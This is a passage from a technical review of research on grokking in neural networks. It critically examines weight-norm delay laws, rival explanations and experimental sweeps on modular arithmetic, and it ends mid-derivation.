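Their more exact formula gives the delay as D²/(αβε), where D is the distance to the nearest minimum of the penalised loss and ε is the tolerance. This can only be an upper limit, although they state it as the time required. Under weight decay, the invisible weights of a linear model need only about ln(D²/ε)/(2αβ) steps. For D = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is about 4.6/(αβ) steps, whereas the formula gives 10,000/(αβ).

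An L1 penalty doesn't always lead to grokking. Prieto and colleagues note that Nanda and colleagues found no grokking in transformers with this penalty. Prieto and colleagues suggest that scaling enlarges large weights most, while the L1 penalty pulls on all weights equally and may be too weak to limit the large ones.

Golechha (2024) extended the objection to real data. According to Truong and colleagues, networks grokked on MNIST (handwritten digits) and IMDb (film reviews) with norms outside the expected range, and some did so without weight decay and with a rising norm. Golechha concluded that the norm correlates with grokking but does not cause it. Runs like these show that a falling norm isn't necessary for grokking, but they don't show that the norm has no causal role, for the same reason as in the aspirin example. Golechha also tracked activation sparsity, the share of hidden units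 that are inactive, and *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) cites the finding that it levels off before grokking.

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, solve a model in which weight decay is unnecessary and can do harm. Each input contains one core feature that always gives the right answer but is faint, with strength ε, and d nuisance features that are pure noise. The model quickly uses the noise to fit most of its n training examples. The contribution c of the core feature grows much more slowly, roughly as

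dc/dt = 2εq c(1 − c) − 2λc,

where q is the share of the training answers that the noise can't account for, about 1 − d/n when weight decay is weak. A faint signal makes the delay long, and so does a value of d close to n. If λ is zero, c eventually reaches 1. If λ is at least εq, the core feature dies out. With 400 examples, 360 nuisance features and ε = 0.01, a weight decay of 0.001 is already too much.

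The model groks only when d is smaller than n, because then the noise can't fit every training answer. When d is larger than n, the noise fits them all, nothing pushes the core feature to grow, and test accuracy ends at chance. Networks on modular arithmetic can memorise even random answers perfectly, so they look more like the second case, in which the model never groks. The model clearly shows that delays don't require weight decay, but it is a poor guide to what happens in a transformer.

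### Equal norms, different delays

Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, tested whether a small norm is sufficient by comparing networks that started with equal norms. They trained a network on addition modulo 67 until it grokked, deleted its smallest weights, and reset the rest to their original random values. They call the resulting sparse network a grokked ticket. When they retrained it, its test accuracy rose almost together with its training accuracy.

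Deleting weights also lowers the norm, so they scaled down the starting weights of two full networks, one to match the ticket's Euclidean norm and the other to match its L1 norm. Both generalised much later than the ticket. The choice of which connections to keep made the difference, not sparsity itself, since networks that other methods had pruned before training did worse than the full network. The ticket also developed periodic weights far earlier.

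This comparison is limited evidence against the norm-based account, because the norms were equal only at the start and the delay law uses the norm at memorisation. Afterwards the Euclidean norms of all the networks fell as test accuracy rose, and settled in a similar range. The ticket also had an advantage, because its connections came from a network that had already found the rule. Tickets taken from the network before it had grokked didn't fully generalise.

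In another experiment, Minegishi and colleagues froze the weights of a memorising network and only searched for connections to delete. Test accuracy reached 92% after 2,000 epochs, compared with 100% for ordinary training with weight decay. They present this as generalisation through structure alone. But deleting a connection sets its weight to zero, so the norm of the remaining network fell too.

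Notsawo and colleagues give a clearer case, in which weight decay leads to the wrong solution. The task is to recover a list of numbers, nearly all zero, from a few measurements. Suppose the true list is (1, 0) and the only measurement is 2a₁ + a₂ = 2. The solution with the smallest Euclidean norm is (0.8, 0.4), which is wrong, while the one with the smallest L1 norm is the true list. In their experiments, weight decay alone caused a sudden change in the test error but no generalisation. This objection depends on the task, however. For modular addition, Gu and colleagues proved that the smallest-norm solutions do generalise when the table is large enough.

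Even on modular addition, the outcome can depend on which pairs the network sees. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, reproduced grokking modulo 97 by training on a random half of the addition table. They then changed only the split, so that a + b and b + a were always either both in the training set or both in the validation set. Validation accuracy then stayed low throughout training over ten random seeds.

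The number of training pairs was the same, but they contained less information. A random half of the table includes about 74% of the distinct sums in at least one order, while the new division includes only 50%. As the researchers separated more of the mirrored pairs, grokking gradually returned. But half of the distinct sums can be enough for a suitable network. Minegishi and colleagues used only 40% of them, in a network that adds the two embeddings and so can't tell a + b from b + a.

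The same count slightly weakens Kumar and colleagues' example. With 90% of the table in the training set, a network that learned only that order doesn't matter could answer about 86% of the held-out pairs.

Tian and colleagues explain their result through low-loss regions, the sets of weights that do well on a given set of examples. They argue that a network groks if the regions for the training and validation examples overlap only partly and training reaches the overlap late. The first condition is close to restating the problem, because there could be no delay if every network that fitted the training examples also fitted the validation examples. The second does not explain what moves the network into the overlap, though they name weight decay and the learning rate as influences. Their experiment gives good reason not to predict grokking from the size of the training set alone, but their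 theory is compatible with the norm account.

### What else might set the pace

Besides their counterexample, Kumar and colleagues offer a reason why the norm and grokking should be correlated. They multiply the network's output by a constant α. If α is large, a tiny change in the weights is enough to fit the training data, so the features hardly move and the network is lazy. On MNIST, and in the student-teacher task from *Omnigrok*, they removed the delay by lowering α without changing the starting weights. In the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues, the delay almost vanished at α = 0.15. *Position* (2025), an essay on simplified models of learning, adopts this view and treats grokking as the result of poor initialisation.

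These experiments separate the norm from laziness less cleanly than they seem to. In a simple two-layer network, doubling every weight multiplies the output by four, just as multiplying α by four does. Kumar and colleagues confirm that different combinations of starting weight size σ and output scale α have the same effect when σ²α is the same. Lowering α is therefore much like starting with smaller weights. The result does show that we can conclude little from a norm unless we know how the weights translate into scores.

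They also varied both weight decay and the laziness parameter α. With weight decay 1 and α = 0.5, the transformer showed a long delay. Raising weight decay to 5 removed the delay, and then raising α to 1.4 brought it back. Under the delay law, a norm ratio of 13 would have to rise to 13⁵, or about 370,000, to offset the fivefold increase in weight decay.

The experiment is decisive only if the learning rate stayed the same. Kumar and colleagues recommend dividing the learning rate by α² to keep early training at the same speed. If they did so here, the learning rate fell by a factor of 7.8, and the delay law by itself predicts a delay about 1.6 times the original.

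The length of the delay doesn't distinguish the two accounts either. Kumar and colleagues cite a proof that weight decay changes a network's features at a rate proportional to λ, so their account also predicts a delay proportional to 1/λ. They call the lazy-to-rich transition sufficient for grokking but not necessary, because the transformer departed from its linear approximation early in training and still grokked late. Prieto and colleagues add that in deeper networks, or under cross-entropy without regularisation, no value of α produced grokking where it was absent.

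Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, dispute that there is a lazy phase at all. They divide a network into an encoder, which turns the input into a list of features, and a readout, the last layer, which turns the features into scores. To judge the encoder separately, they train a fresh readout on its features at various points in training and test how well that readout performs. They also measure how far they can compress the features at random before the classes become inseparable.

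On modular addition, permutations and sparse parity, the encoder improved slowly from early in training, while the readout quickly specialised in the training examples. Grokking then requires only that the readout learn faster than the encoder, with no sudden switch. This agrees with the gradual circuit formation that Nanda and colleagues saw. It doesn't explain what sets the encoder's speed, which could well depend partly on weight decay. Chou and colleagues also re-examined the MNIST example from *Omnigrok* and attribute its delay to an unusual training set-up that damages the features early in training.

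In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) argue that the important quantity is the effective learning rate, the size of an update relative to the size of the weights. For an optimiser like Adam this is η/‖θ‖, where η is the learning rate and ‖θ‖ is the weight norm. In the standard runs, the norm falls from about 62 at memorisation to about 17 after grokking. A step of the same length then turns the weights 3.6 times as far, so the network can change its features faster. On this account, weight decay would speed up grokking by making each step turn the weights further, whether or not small weights are good in themselves.

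Lyle and colleagues trained transformers on 20% of the pairs modulo 117 for a million steps. Nearly all the networks fitted their training data within about 1,000 steps. They inserted normalisation layers, which remove most of the influence of weight size on the output, and rescaled the weights to their initial norm after each update. This let them set the effective learning rate directly. Raising it could trigger grokking at any point in training without a fall in the norm. The learning rates that triggered grokking also made the features change faster.

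Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, suggest that random noise ends the plateau. Training on small batches makes the gradient noisy, and they picture a network stuck in a valley of the loss until the noise happens to kick it over the edge. The expected wait τ follows a law from chemistry,

ln τ = ln τ₀ + constant × B/η,

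where B is the batch size. They tested this on a three-layer linear network with 170 weights and two features to learn. Networks that they placed in the valley took about 5,500 epochs to get out, against about ten for networks that started from random weights. When they varied the learning rate, the escape times fitted the law closely, with R² = 0.991.

This is a poor explanation of grokking on modular addition. Nanda and colleagues, and Prieto and colleagues, saw networks grok even though they used the whole training set at every step, which left no batch noise to provide the kick. The law also implies that halving the learning rate would square τ/τ₀, but Pracher and colleagues found that it only doubles the time to generalise. The explanation still depends on the norm, too, because the penalty on the squared norm creates the valley.

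### The norm camp's reply

In their weight-norm paper, Truong and colleagues answer several of these critics by name and concede a good deal to them. They claim only that the norm controls the timing of grokking where it sets the scale of the network's output, not that it causes grokking everywhere. They expect this control to weaken or disappear in networks with normalisation layers, under penalties on something other than the Euclidean norm, and on tasks whose solutions have no characteristic norm. The delay law is narrower still, covering only training with weight decay, because its formula divides by λ. Boursier and colleagues note that without weight decay the transition tends to come much later and less sharply, which is consistent with the view that weight decay speeds up a process that can happen without it.

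The reply reconciles the delay law with the networks that grokked without weight decay, but the objection still stands because grokking doesn't require a falling norm. A law restricted to weight decay explains only one route to grokking and leaves out even the best-known run of 2022. The ⊥Grad transformer also shows that training without weight decay doesn't always delay generalisation.

The results on other penalties weaken the norm account less. The main idea of Boursier and colleagues' theorem is that a weak penalty slowly moves a fitted network towards better solutions, and the Euclidean norm is one of several possible penalties. The results do show that the Euclidean norm is not a general measure of progress.

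The objection that a small norm isn't sufficient applies within the regime the law covers, since Minegishi and colleagues trained with a weight decay of 1. Their networks had equal starting norms but very different delays, so the direction of the weights must matter as well as their norm. The angle condition in the first-passage theory already allows for this.

It is harder to decide whether the norm is only a correlate. The theories of Kumar and colleagues and of Lyle and colleagues both imply that changing the norm would change the delay, the first by altering how lazy the network is and the second by altering how far each update turns the weights. The norm would then be an indirect cause of the delay, which is a weaker objection to the norm-based account than Golechha's.

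Lyle and colleagues' version implies that a higher learning rate should make up for a larger norm, so it can be tested against the norm account. Truong and colleagues reply to this point with their norm clamp, which holds the norm at a chosen value while the learning rate varies.

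## Do the timing predictions hold?

The delay law predicts that the grokking delay is inversely proportional to the weight decay λ and the learning rate η, and proportional to the logarithm of the norm ratio V_mem/V_post. Rival theories also predict a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ), so only the logarithm distinguishes the norm account. In their delay-law paper, Truong and colleagues tested each part of the law by changing one setting of the standard transformer at a time. In two papers, they have also tried to use the norm to forecast when a network will grok.

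### Weight decay

Truong and colleagues trained ten networks at each of eight values of λ, with p = 97. All ten grokked at every value from 0.1 to 1. None did at 0.01 or below within 15,000 steps, three did at λ = 2, and none did at λ = 5.

For the range where grokking was reliable, they list T_grok and a "norm-adjusted" time, which is λ × delay divided by ln(V_mem/V_post). Multiplying back recovers the delays. The last column gives what the corrected delay law, with 2ηλ in the denominator, predicts from their norms:

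| λ | T_grok | Delay | λ × delay | Norm-adjusted time | Delay under the corrected law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12,700 | 12,130 | 1,213 | 625 | 9,700 |
| 0.3 | 4,900 | 4,190 | 1,256 | 530 | 3,950 |
| 0.5 | 3,150 | 2,150 | 1,073 | 447 | 2,400 |
| 1 | 2,100 | 990 | 990 | 434 | 1,140 |

Taking the norms into account makes the fit slightly worse. λ × delay would be constant if the delay were simply proportional to 1/λ, and the norm-adjusted time would be constant if the full formula were right. The largest value of λ × delay is 1.27 times the smallest, compared with 1.44 times for the norm-adjusted time.

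The delay, not counting the time to memorise, is about twelve times as long at λ = 0.1 as at λ = 1. This is closer to the factor of ten predicted by a plain 1/λ rule than to the 8.5 predicted by the full formula, which is lower because the logarithm of the norm ratio is smaller at λ = 0.1 (1.94) than at λ = 1 (2.28). Truong and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from T_grok, which is only six times as long at λ = 0.1. They attribute the shortfall from ten to the norm ratio, but T_grok includes the time to memorise.

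The corrected law has no fitted constant, and its predictions are all within about 20% of the measured delays. With the published constant, the predictions would be twice as long. However, the logarithm only ranges from 1.94 to 2.40 in these runs, so they provide little evidence about whether the delay depends on it.

V_mem also poses a practical problem, because its value depends partly on how often the researchers check accuracy. At the same settings (p = 97, λ = 1), it averages 2,648 in this experiment, 3,716 in the ten standard runs and 4,297 in the sweep over moduli. The averaged times suggest that the researchers checked accuracy every 500, 200 and 50 steps respectively. Less frequent checks detect memorisation later, when the norm has already begun to fall, and so give a lower V_mem.

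In a second sweep in the first-passage paper, Truong and colleagues trained on 40% of the pairs and used all of them at every step. From λ = 0.097 to λ = 2, a twentyfold range, T_grok × λ stayed between 2,800 and 4,900 steps. Networks at λ = 2 grokked after about 1,400 steps, so the failures at λ = 2 in the earlier paper don't mark a general limit. At λ = 0.01, no network grokked within 50,000 steps, but a 1/λ rule would put grokking at around 300,000 steps.

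### Learning rate

The evidence on the learning rate is contradictory. If T_grok is proportional to 1/η, the product T_grok × η should stay the same. In the delay-law paper, Truong and colleagues found this, with five networks at each learning rate:

| η | Mean T_grok | T_grok × η |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 840 | 1.68 |
| 0.001 | 1,760 | 1.76 |
| 0.0005 | 5,280 | 2.64 |
| 0.0002 | 35,680 | 7.14 |
| 0.0001 | 100,350 | 10.04 |

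Cutting the learning rate by a factor of 20 made grokking take 119 times as long. The researchers nevertheless count this as confirmation, because a straight line of T_grok against 1/η fits with R² = 0.92. With η in thousandths, their line is

T_grok = 10,620/η − 10,689.

At η = 0.002, the fitted line predicts grokking at −5,379 steps, which is impossible because it is well before training begins. The prediction is also slightly negative at the standard learning rate. R² is high because the two slowest settings are so far from the others that almost any rising line would fit fairly well.

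Truong and colleagues suggest that the noise floor, ησ²/λ, explains why the product rises. But lowering the learning rate lowers the floor, which makes V_post easier to reach, so the product should fall. They also suggest that V_mem may depend on the learning rate, but to explain the rise from 1.76 to 10.04, this dependence would have to increase the norm ratio from about 13 to over two million.

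They then varied learning rate and weight decay together on a three-by-three grid. They report that T_grok × ηλ clusters around a common trend, with a mean of 9.58, but the standard deviation was 2.7 times the mean, which is too much spread to call a cluster. At the standard settings the product is only 1.76, so a few very slow runs must account for most of the mean. These were probably runs at λ = 2, since the three networks that grokked at that value in the weight-decay sweep took about 44,000 steps, which gives a product of 87.

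In the first-passage sweep, by contrast, Truong and colleagues report median grokking times of 1,700 steps at η = 0.002, 7,000 at 0.0005 and 35,600 at 0.0001. Multiplying each time by η gives 3.4, 3.5 and 3.6, which is nearly constant. The two sweeps differ in batch size and in the amount of training data, and either could explain the disagreement. The much larger sweeps by Pracher and colleagues also found times proportional to 1/(ηλ), so the sweep in the delay-law paper looks like the exception.

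### The norm ratio

To test the logarithm, Truong and colleagues varied the modulus, which changes both norms. They trained seven networks at each of seven moduli:

| p | Measured delay | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | 2,086 | 1,679 |
| 67 | 1,715 | 1,610 |
| 89 | 1,328 | 1,416 |
| 97 | 950 | 1,322 |
| 101 | 942 | 1,326 |
| 113 | 671 | 1,119 |
| 127 | 585 | 1,004 |

The formula gets the direction right, but the measured delay falls by a factor of 3.6 and the formula's by only 1.7.

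Over the 49 individual runs, the researchers report a correlation of 0.91 between the measured delay and the formula's prediction. A correlation this high shows that the points lie near some straight line, but the law requires them to lie near the line where measured and predicted delays are equal. The best-fit line through the seven averages has a slope of about 2.2 rather than 1, and it reaches zero measured delay where the formula still predicts about 820 steps.

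Truong and colleagues report a slope of 1.08, but a slope near 1 does not show here that the predictions are accurate. The reported slope is hard to reproduce from the predictions in their table. Doubling every prediction, which is the effect of using the published constant ηλ in place of 2ηλ, gives a similar slope of 1.10. The doubled predictions run from about 2,000 to 3,400 steps, which is longer than the measured delay at every modulus and more than three times as long at p = 127.

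The modulus p predicts the delay at least as well as the formula does. Across the seven averages, the delay's correlation with p is −0.98, compared with 0.97 for the formula. These networks trained on half of each table, or about 1,400 pairs at p = 53 and 8,100 at p = 127. More data was already known to shorten the delay, and this sweep can't separate that effect from the effect of the norm ratio.

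The first-passage paper contains another hint that the norm ratio matters little. Truong and colleagues regressed their results on one variable at a time and found an R² of 0.98 for the learning rate, 0.99 for weight decay, but only 0.08 for the logarithm of the norm ratio.

### Modular multiplication

Truong and colleagues also trained 20 networks on multiplication, at four moduli, and all of them grokked. At p = 97 the delay was 3,320 steps, about 3.5 times as long as for addition. V_mem was also larger, at 9,622, and the researchers say that the larger norm ratio directly predicts the longer delay. But the logarithm of the norm ratio is 3.20 for multiplication and 2.64 for addition, so the delay should be only 1.2 times as long.

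No single constant fits both addition and multiplication. The corrected law gives a delay of about 1,600 steps for multiplication, half the measured value. The published constant gives about 3,200, which is close, but its prediction for addition is nearly three times too long.

The difference between the tasks is itself suspicious, because multiplication modulo a prime p, like division in the 2022 experiments, is a relabelled version of addition modulo p − 1, apart from zero. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, and multiplying powers means adding exponents. Truong and colleagues attribute the larger norm to the "richer combinatorial structure" of multiplication tables, but only 193 of the 9,409 pairs include zero, and the rest have the same structure as an addition table.

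Multiplication and addition behave alike in the first-passage paper. Truong and colleagues found that held-out accuracy jumped at a squared norm of about 2,400 for multiplication and 2,300 for addition, and that the norm shrank at nearly the same rate. The long delays in the earlier paper therefore seem more likely to come from some unreported difference in set-up than from multiplication itself.

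### A forecast from the first hundred steps

The delay-law formula needs V_post, which nobody knows until the network has grokked. To turn it into a forecast, Truong and colleagues propose recording V_mem, following the squared norm for another 50 to 100 steps, and fitting the curve

V = Aρᵗ + C.

Here C is the estimate of V_post and 1 − ρ is the estimate of the contraction rate, the fraction by which the squared norm falls per step after memorisation, so the forecast delay is ln(V_mem/C)/(1 − ρ). If V_mem is no more than twice C, the paper recommends stopping training or increasing the weight decay. Otherwise it recommends training for 1.5 times the forecast delay.

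In a test on 60 networks, the method had a reported mean error of 34.6%, and its forecast was too long for 57 of them. That error is manageable for someone budgeting computer time, but the test is a weak one for the law because every network had the same modulus, learning rate and weight decay. The delays had a standard deviation of about 19% of their mean, so always guessing the mean delay, without using the norm, would have given an average error of about 15%.

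Even the 34.6% figure may make the method look more accurate than it is. Ten of the 60 networks are the standard runs, for which the paper lists individual forecasts averaging 1,251 steps. Like the predictions for different moduli, these forecasts match division by 0.002 rather than by the fitted rate that the method requires. The fitted rate of about 0.0014 would give about 1,800 steps, 80% longer than the measured delay.

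A window of 100 steps is also very short. At the fitted rate, the squared norm falls by little more than a tenth in that time, so the curve is still almost straight and gives little information about where it will level off.

### The first-passage law

Truong and colleagues improved on this in the first-passage paper. They replaced V_post with V⋆, the squared norm at which held-out accuracy reaches 50%, and added a correction factor κ for AdamW:

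delay = ln(V_mem/V⋆) / (2κηλ).

κ is the measured rate at which ln V falls after memorisation, divided by the free-shrinkage rate 2ηλ. The researchers estimated both constants from ten runs at η = 0.001, λ = 1 and p = 97, which gave κ = 0.252 and V⋆ = 2,501. They then kept these values for 46 runs at other settings. Each prediction still needs the run's own V_mem, so it can't be made before training starts.

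For η = 0.0001 and λ = 1, the predicted delay is about 31,000 steps, and the median T_grok of the three networks at this setting was 35,600. The prediction assumes that V_mem was about 11,900, as it was at the standard learning rate. The logarithm is then ln(11,900/2,501) = 1.56 and the denominator is 2 × 0.252 × 0.0001 × 1 = 0.0000504, which gives a delay of 1.56/0.0000504, or about 31,000 steps.

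This is a good prediction for a delay ten times as long as any in the calibration. Over the 26 transformer runs that differed only in learning rate or weight decay, the mean error was 17.7%, although the delays covered a 41-fold range. Even repeated runs at one setting differ by about 20%. Using the final norm in place of V⋆, as the delay law does, raised the error to 32.8%. Adding eight runs of a network without attention to the original 26 raised it only from 17.7% to 18.0%.

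The law does much worse when the modulus changes. The table uses the values of V_mem that Truong and colleagues measured at each modulus to work out what the law predicts, with η = 0.001 and λ = 1:

| p | V_mem | Predicted delay | Median T_grok | Mean error of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 7,290 | 2,120 | 8,100 | 69.5% |
| 67 | 8,930 | 2,530 | 4,800 | 45.9% |
| 89 | 11,490 | 3,030 | 2,900 | 9.5% |
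| 113 | 14,140 | 3,440 | 2,600 | 28.0% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 67% for p = 53.) The law predicts that the delay increases with the modulus, but at these settings the measured time decreases. It predicts well at p = 89 because the researchers calibrated it at p = 97, which is close by.

V_mem also rises with p here, whereas it fell with p in the delay-law paper. Truong and colleagues attributed that fall to the limited width of the network, but both networks use 128-dimensional embeddings. A simpler explanation is that the earlier networks took longer to memorise larger tables, 1,086 steps at p = 127 compared with 250 at p = 53, so weight decay had more time to shrink the weights before memorisation.

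The researchers trace the errors to V⋆, which varies with the modulus. It was about 1,200 at p = 53 and 3,300 at p = 113. Using the correct V⋆ for p = 53 raises the predicted delay to only about 3,600 steps, less than half the observed 8,100.

### A rule that ignores the norm

Truong and colleagues noticed that V⋆ is a fairly stable fraction of V_mem, about 0.195 in the one-layer transformer, and they suggest building this into the law. But if V⋆ is always 0.195 × V_mem, then ln(V_mem/V⋆) is always ln(1/0.195), or 1.63. The norms cancel, and with κ = 0.252 the law becomes

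delay = 3.2/(ηλ).

Under the proposed refinement, the network would still grok when its norm had shrunk by a certain factor, but predicting when this happens would not require measuring the norm.

How would such a rule have scored on the 46 runs? At the calibration setting the transformer grokked after about 3,000 steps, so the simplest version is T_grok = 3/(ηλ). Compared with the median grokking time at each setting, weighted by the number of runs, its average error is:

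| Test runs | First-passage law | 3/(ηλ) |
|---|---|---|
| 26 transformer runs, other η or λ | 17.7% | 22% |
| 8 runs without attention | about 19% | 5% |
| 12 runs at other moduli | 38% | 30% |
| All 46 | 23.3% | 21% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the law, since medians leave out some of the variation between runs, but measuring V_mem improves the predictions very little overall. It helps when weight decay is weak, presumably because networks then memorise with larger norms. At λ = 0.3 the plain rule's prediction is 39% too short, while the law's mean error is 23%. For all four of the other moduli, using V_mem makes the predictions worse than the plain rule's.

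### An independent sweep

Outside this group, Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained 384 networks with two hidden layers and no attention, on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. The settings covered three widths H and four values each of the learning rate, the weight decay and the share D of the table used for training. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 reached 95% test accuracy within 150,000 steps. The best power law for them was

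T_grok ∝ H^(−0.27) D^(−2.04) η^(−0.50) λ^(−0.64),

with R² = 0.73. On this fit, doubling the weight decay shortens the time by only 36%, where the delay law says it should halve if the norms stay the same. Doubling the training share cuts the time to a quarter, and neither of Truong and colleagues' forecasts has a term for data.

The small exponents for η and λ are weaker evidence against a 1/(ηλ) rule than they seem. T_grok includes the time to memorise, which matters a lot in this sweep because generalisation sometimes followed memorisation by only 100 steps. The fit also excludes the 59 networks that hadn't generalised by step 150,000. Most of these had low weight decay, so the slowest runs are missing where the rule predicts the longest times.

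Kataria also proposes a critical weight decay near λ = 1, below which generalisation is "structurally suppressed". Nearly all networks grokked at λ = 1 or more, and fewer than 60% did at 0.1. But more than half still grokked at around 0.1, which is a high rate if generalisation is suppressed there, and in one configuration with λ = 0.1 all five seeds grokked, after about 13,000 steps. It seems simpler to suppose that networks with weak weight decay grok slowly and that training ended before some of them had done so.

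Kataria's measurements of the norm are more informative. They cover 20 runs, 14 of which had a substantial delay. In all 14, the norm was lower at generalisation than at memorisation, with a median ratio of 0.42. Kataria conjectures that networks generalise when the ratio falls to somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5. The median ratio is also the best independent support for any of Truong and colleagues' numbers, because its square is 0.18, very close to the 0.195 they found for V⋆/V_mem in a different kind of network.

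It also fits Kataria's other finding, that the norm at memorisation does not predict T_grok. The rank correlation was 0.06, where 1 would mean that networks with larger norms always took longer. There should be no correlation if networks generalise at a fixed fraction of their norm at memorisation. The calibrated first-passage law instead assumes that they generalise at a fixed norm, so a larger starting norm should mean a longer wait. But with about 14 runs, the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.6. The runs also differed in learning rate, weight decay and data, and any of these differences could hide an effect that depends only on the logarithm of the norm.

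According to Kataria, the rate at which the norm falls predicts T_grok, and networks whose norms fall faster grok earlier. The paper gives no figure for this, and an appendix lists a correlation above 0.5 as a prediction still to be tested. Some such link is almost unavoidable, because if every network generalises when its norm has fallen to about 0.42 of its starting value, those whose norms fall faster will generalise sooner, whether or not the norm plays any part in causing it.

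### How predictable is a single run?

Kataria trained most configurations only once, but ran ten with five seeds each. For those ten, the standard deviation of T_grok was typically 8% of the mean. The text gives a maximum of 18%, but the accompanying table includes one fast configuration at 68%.

Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, studied this variation directly, using a transformer with just 11,856 weights. The main task was addition modulo 10, with 80% of the table for training, and a network counted as having grokked if its held-out accuracy ever reached 70%. The share that did so was 20% without weight decay, 27% at λ = 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and zero at 1. This is the same rise and collapse that Truong and colleagues saw, but the collapse comes at a weight decay where all of their networks grokked. (Ootani's learning rate was three times theirs, which probably contributed.)

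Ootani then trained 300 networks twice, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, changing only the number of CPU threads. The thread count affects the order in which the computer adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. In 49 of the 300 pairs, only one of the two runs grokked, though the totals were similar, with 74 networks grokking on one thread and 81 on four. Switching from a CPU to a GPU changed the outcome for 19 of 100 networks, and the totals were again almost equal, at 86 and 85.

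Any forecast based on the training settings would be the same for both members of each of these pairs. A theory of the delay can at best predict a distribution, which is hard to estimate from a small sample. Ootani calculates that a success rate from ten seeds is uncertain by roughly 15 to 30 percentage points either way. That uncertainty applies to the delay-law paper's result at λ = 2, where three of ten networks grokked.

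In this tiny model, held-out accuracy follows training accuracy closely, so Ootani's results are more about whether a network generalises than how long it takes. But the ten networks that all grokked at λ = 0.1 did so at different times, from about 320 to 760 passes through the data.

The choice of accuracy threshold can matter more than the seed. Truong and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer at their standard settings with 30 seeds. Twenty networks reached 99% held-out accuracy after an average of 3,430 steps, and nine took an average of 27,840. All 29 had reached 95% by step 4,240. In the nine slow networks, the norm fell too far and then grew back, and accuracy dipped below 99% for thousands of steps while it did. A forecast of about 3,500 steps would have been good for all 29 networks at the 95% threshold, but at 99% it would have been too low by an average factor of eight for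 the nine slow ones.

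## Does the norm cause the delay? Interventions on training

Sweeps over the learning rate, weight decay or modulus can't show whether the norm causes the delay, because each of these settings changes much more than the norm. A better test is to change only the norm. Truong and colleagues did this in two of their papers by rescaling the weights after every training step. Other researchers have changed the weight decay partway through training, which affects the norm less directly.

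### Networks grok at similar norms

Networks often grok at about the same norm even when their delays are very different. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained six networks on addition modulo 97 and recorded the root-mean-square weight, which is the norm divided by the square root of the number of weights. Five of the networks had the same width, and their delays ranged from 12,000 to 180,000 steps. These five grokked at an average root-mean-square weight of 0.0219, with a standard deviation of 0.0032, or 14.5% of the average.

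Manir and Rupa emphasise two of these networks, which used different activation functions (the function a hidden unit applies to its input). The ReLU network took 6.9 times as long to grok as the GELU one, and their norms at grokking were 0.0219 and 0.0225. But the GELU network had twice the weight decay. At equal weight decay, the ReLU network took 3.3 times as long, and the norms were still close, at 0.0219 and 0.0236. The norms of the two transformers differed more, at 0.0254 for λ = 1 and 0.0160 for λ = 5. Each figure comes from a single run, logged every 2,000 steps.

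In their weight-norm paper, Truong and colleagues found a tighter pattern in a small network without attention. At p = 59, the norm at grokking stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the training share rose from 30% to 65% of the table, a spread of 1 to 2%. At λ = 3, a tenfold change in the learning rate changed the time to grok sevenfold but the norm by less than 1%. The norm fell with stronger weight decay, from about 63 at λ = 0.3 to 55 at λ = 1 and 49 at λ = 3. It rose with the modulus, from 42 at p = 29 to 67 at p = 97.

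This regularity would appear even if the norm had no effect on grokking. Late in training, the gradient and the weight decay nearly balance, so the norm levels off, and anything that happens afterwards happens at about the same norm. In Manir and Rupa's runs, the norm dropped quickly towards a plateau, and the networks grokked near the bottom of the drop.

The learning-rate result has a similar weakness. Several rival theories predict a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ), and the norm shrinks on the same timescale. Under these theories, raising η would shorten the delay and make the norm shrink faster, whether or not one causes the other.

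### Freezing the norm at memorisation

In the first-passage paper, Truong and colleagues trained twelve one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97. When a network reached 99% training accuracy, they either left it alone or intervened in one of three ways. They also measured how far the weight vector had turned from its direction at memorisation:

| Intervention at memorisation | Networks that grokked | Norm afterwards | Final turn |
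|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | Fell | 75–80° |
| Multiply all weights by 0.9, once | 3 of 3 | Fell | 75–80° |
| Freeze the norm | 0 of 3 | Constant | 13° |
| Remove weight decay | 0 of 3 | Rose | 10° |

The networks that grokked did so after about 2,000 to 4,000 steps. The other six were still at chance when training stopped at step 30,000. Truong and colleagues conclude that weight decay reduces the norm, that the falling norm lets the weights change direction, and that the network groks only if both happen.

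The change in the weight vector's direction matters because shrinking all the weights in proportion generally leaves the network's answers unchanged. In the networks that grokked, the vector had turned by about 47° when held-out accuracy rose, while in the frozen networks it stopped turning near 12°. In 36 further runs with different settings, the turn at grokking averaged 53°, with a standard deviation of 8°.

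The theory behind the 47° angle is less well supported than the measurements. Truong and colleagues calibrated their formula at p = 89, used it to predict 47.2° at p = 97, and observed 47.8°. But the norm at memorisation is almost the same for both moduli, so the formula predicts almost the same angle for both. It implies an angle of about 48.3° at p = 89, so assuming no change would have been just as accurate.

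The theorem also subtracts twice the error of a linear approximation from the change in scores needed to correct the answers. The paper estimates that this change is about 800 and that the error could be as large as 1,450. With an error that large, the result is negative (800 − 2,900), and the theorem requires no turn. The 47° is therefore an empirical regularity. The small turn in the frozen networks doesn't explain their failure either, since a network that keeps giving the same answers would not be expected to turn far.

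The paper is also inconsistent about which change delays the network. The measured time constants are about 1,200 steps for the norm and about 4,800 for the direction, which would make the change in direction slower, but in its commentary on the experiment the paper describes the shrinking norm as the slower process.

Freezing the norm and removing weight decay look like two independent tests, but they are almost the same intervention. Let u be the gradient term in AdamW, and let c be the factor that restores the norm after a step. The new weights are

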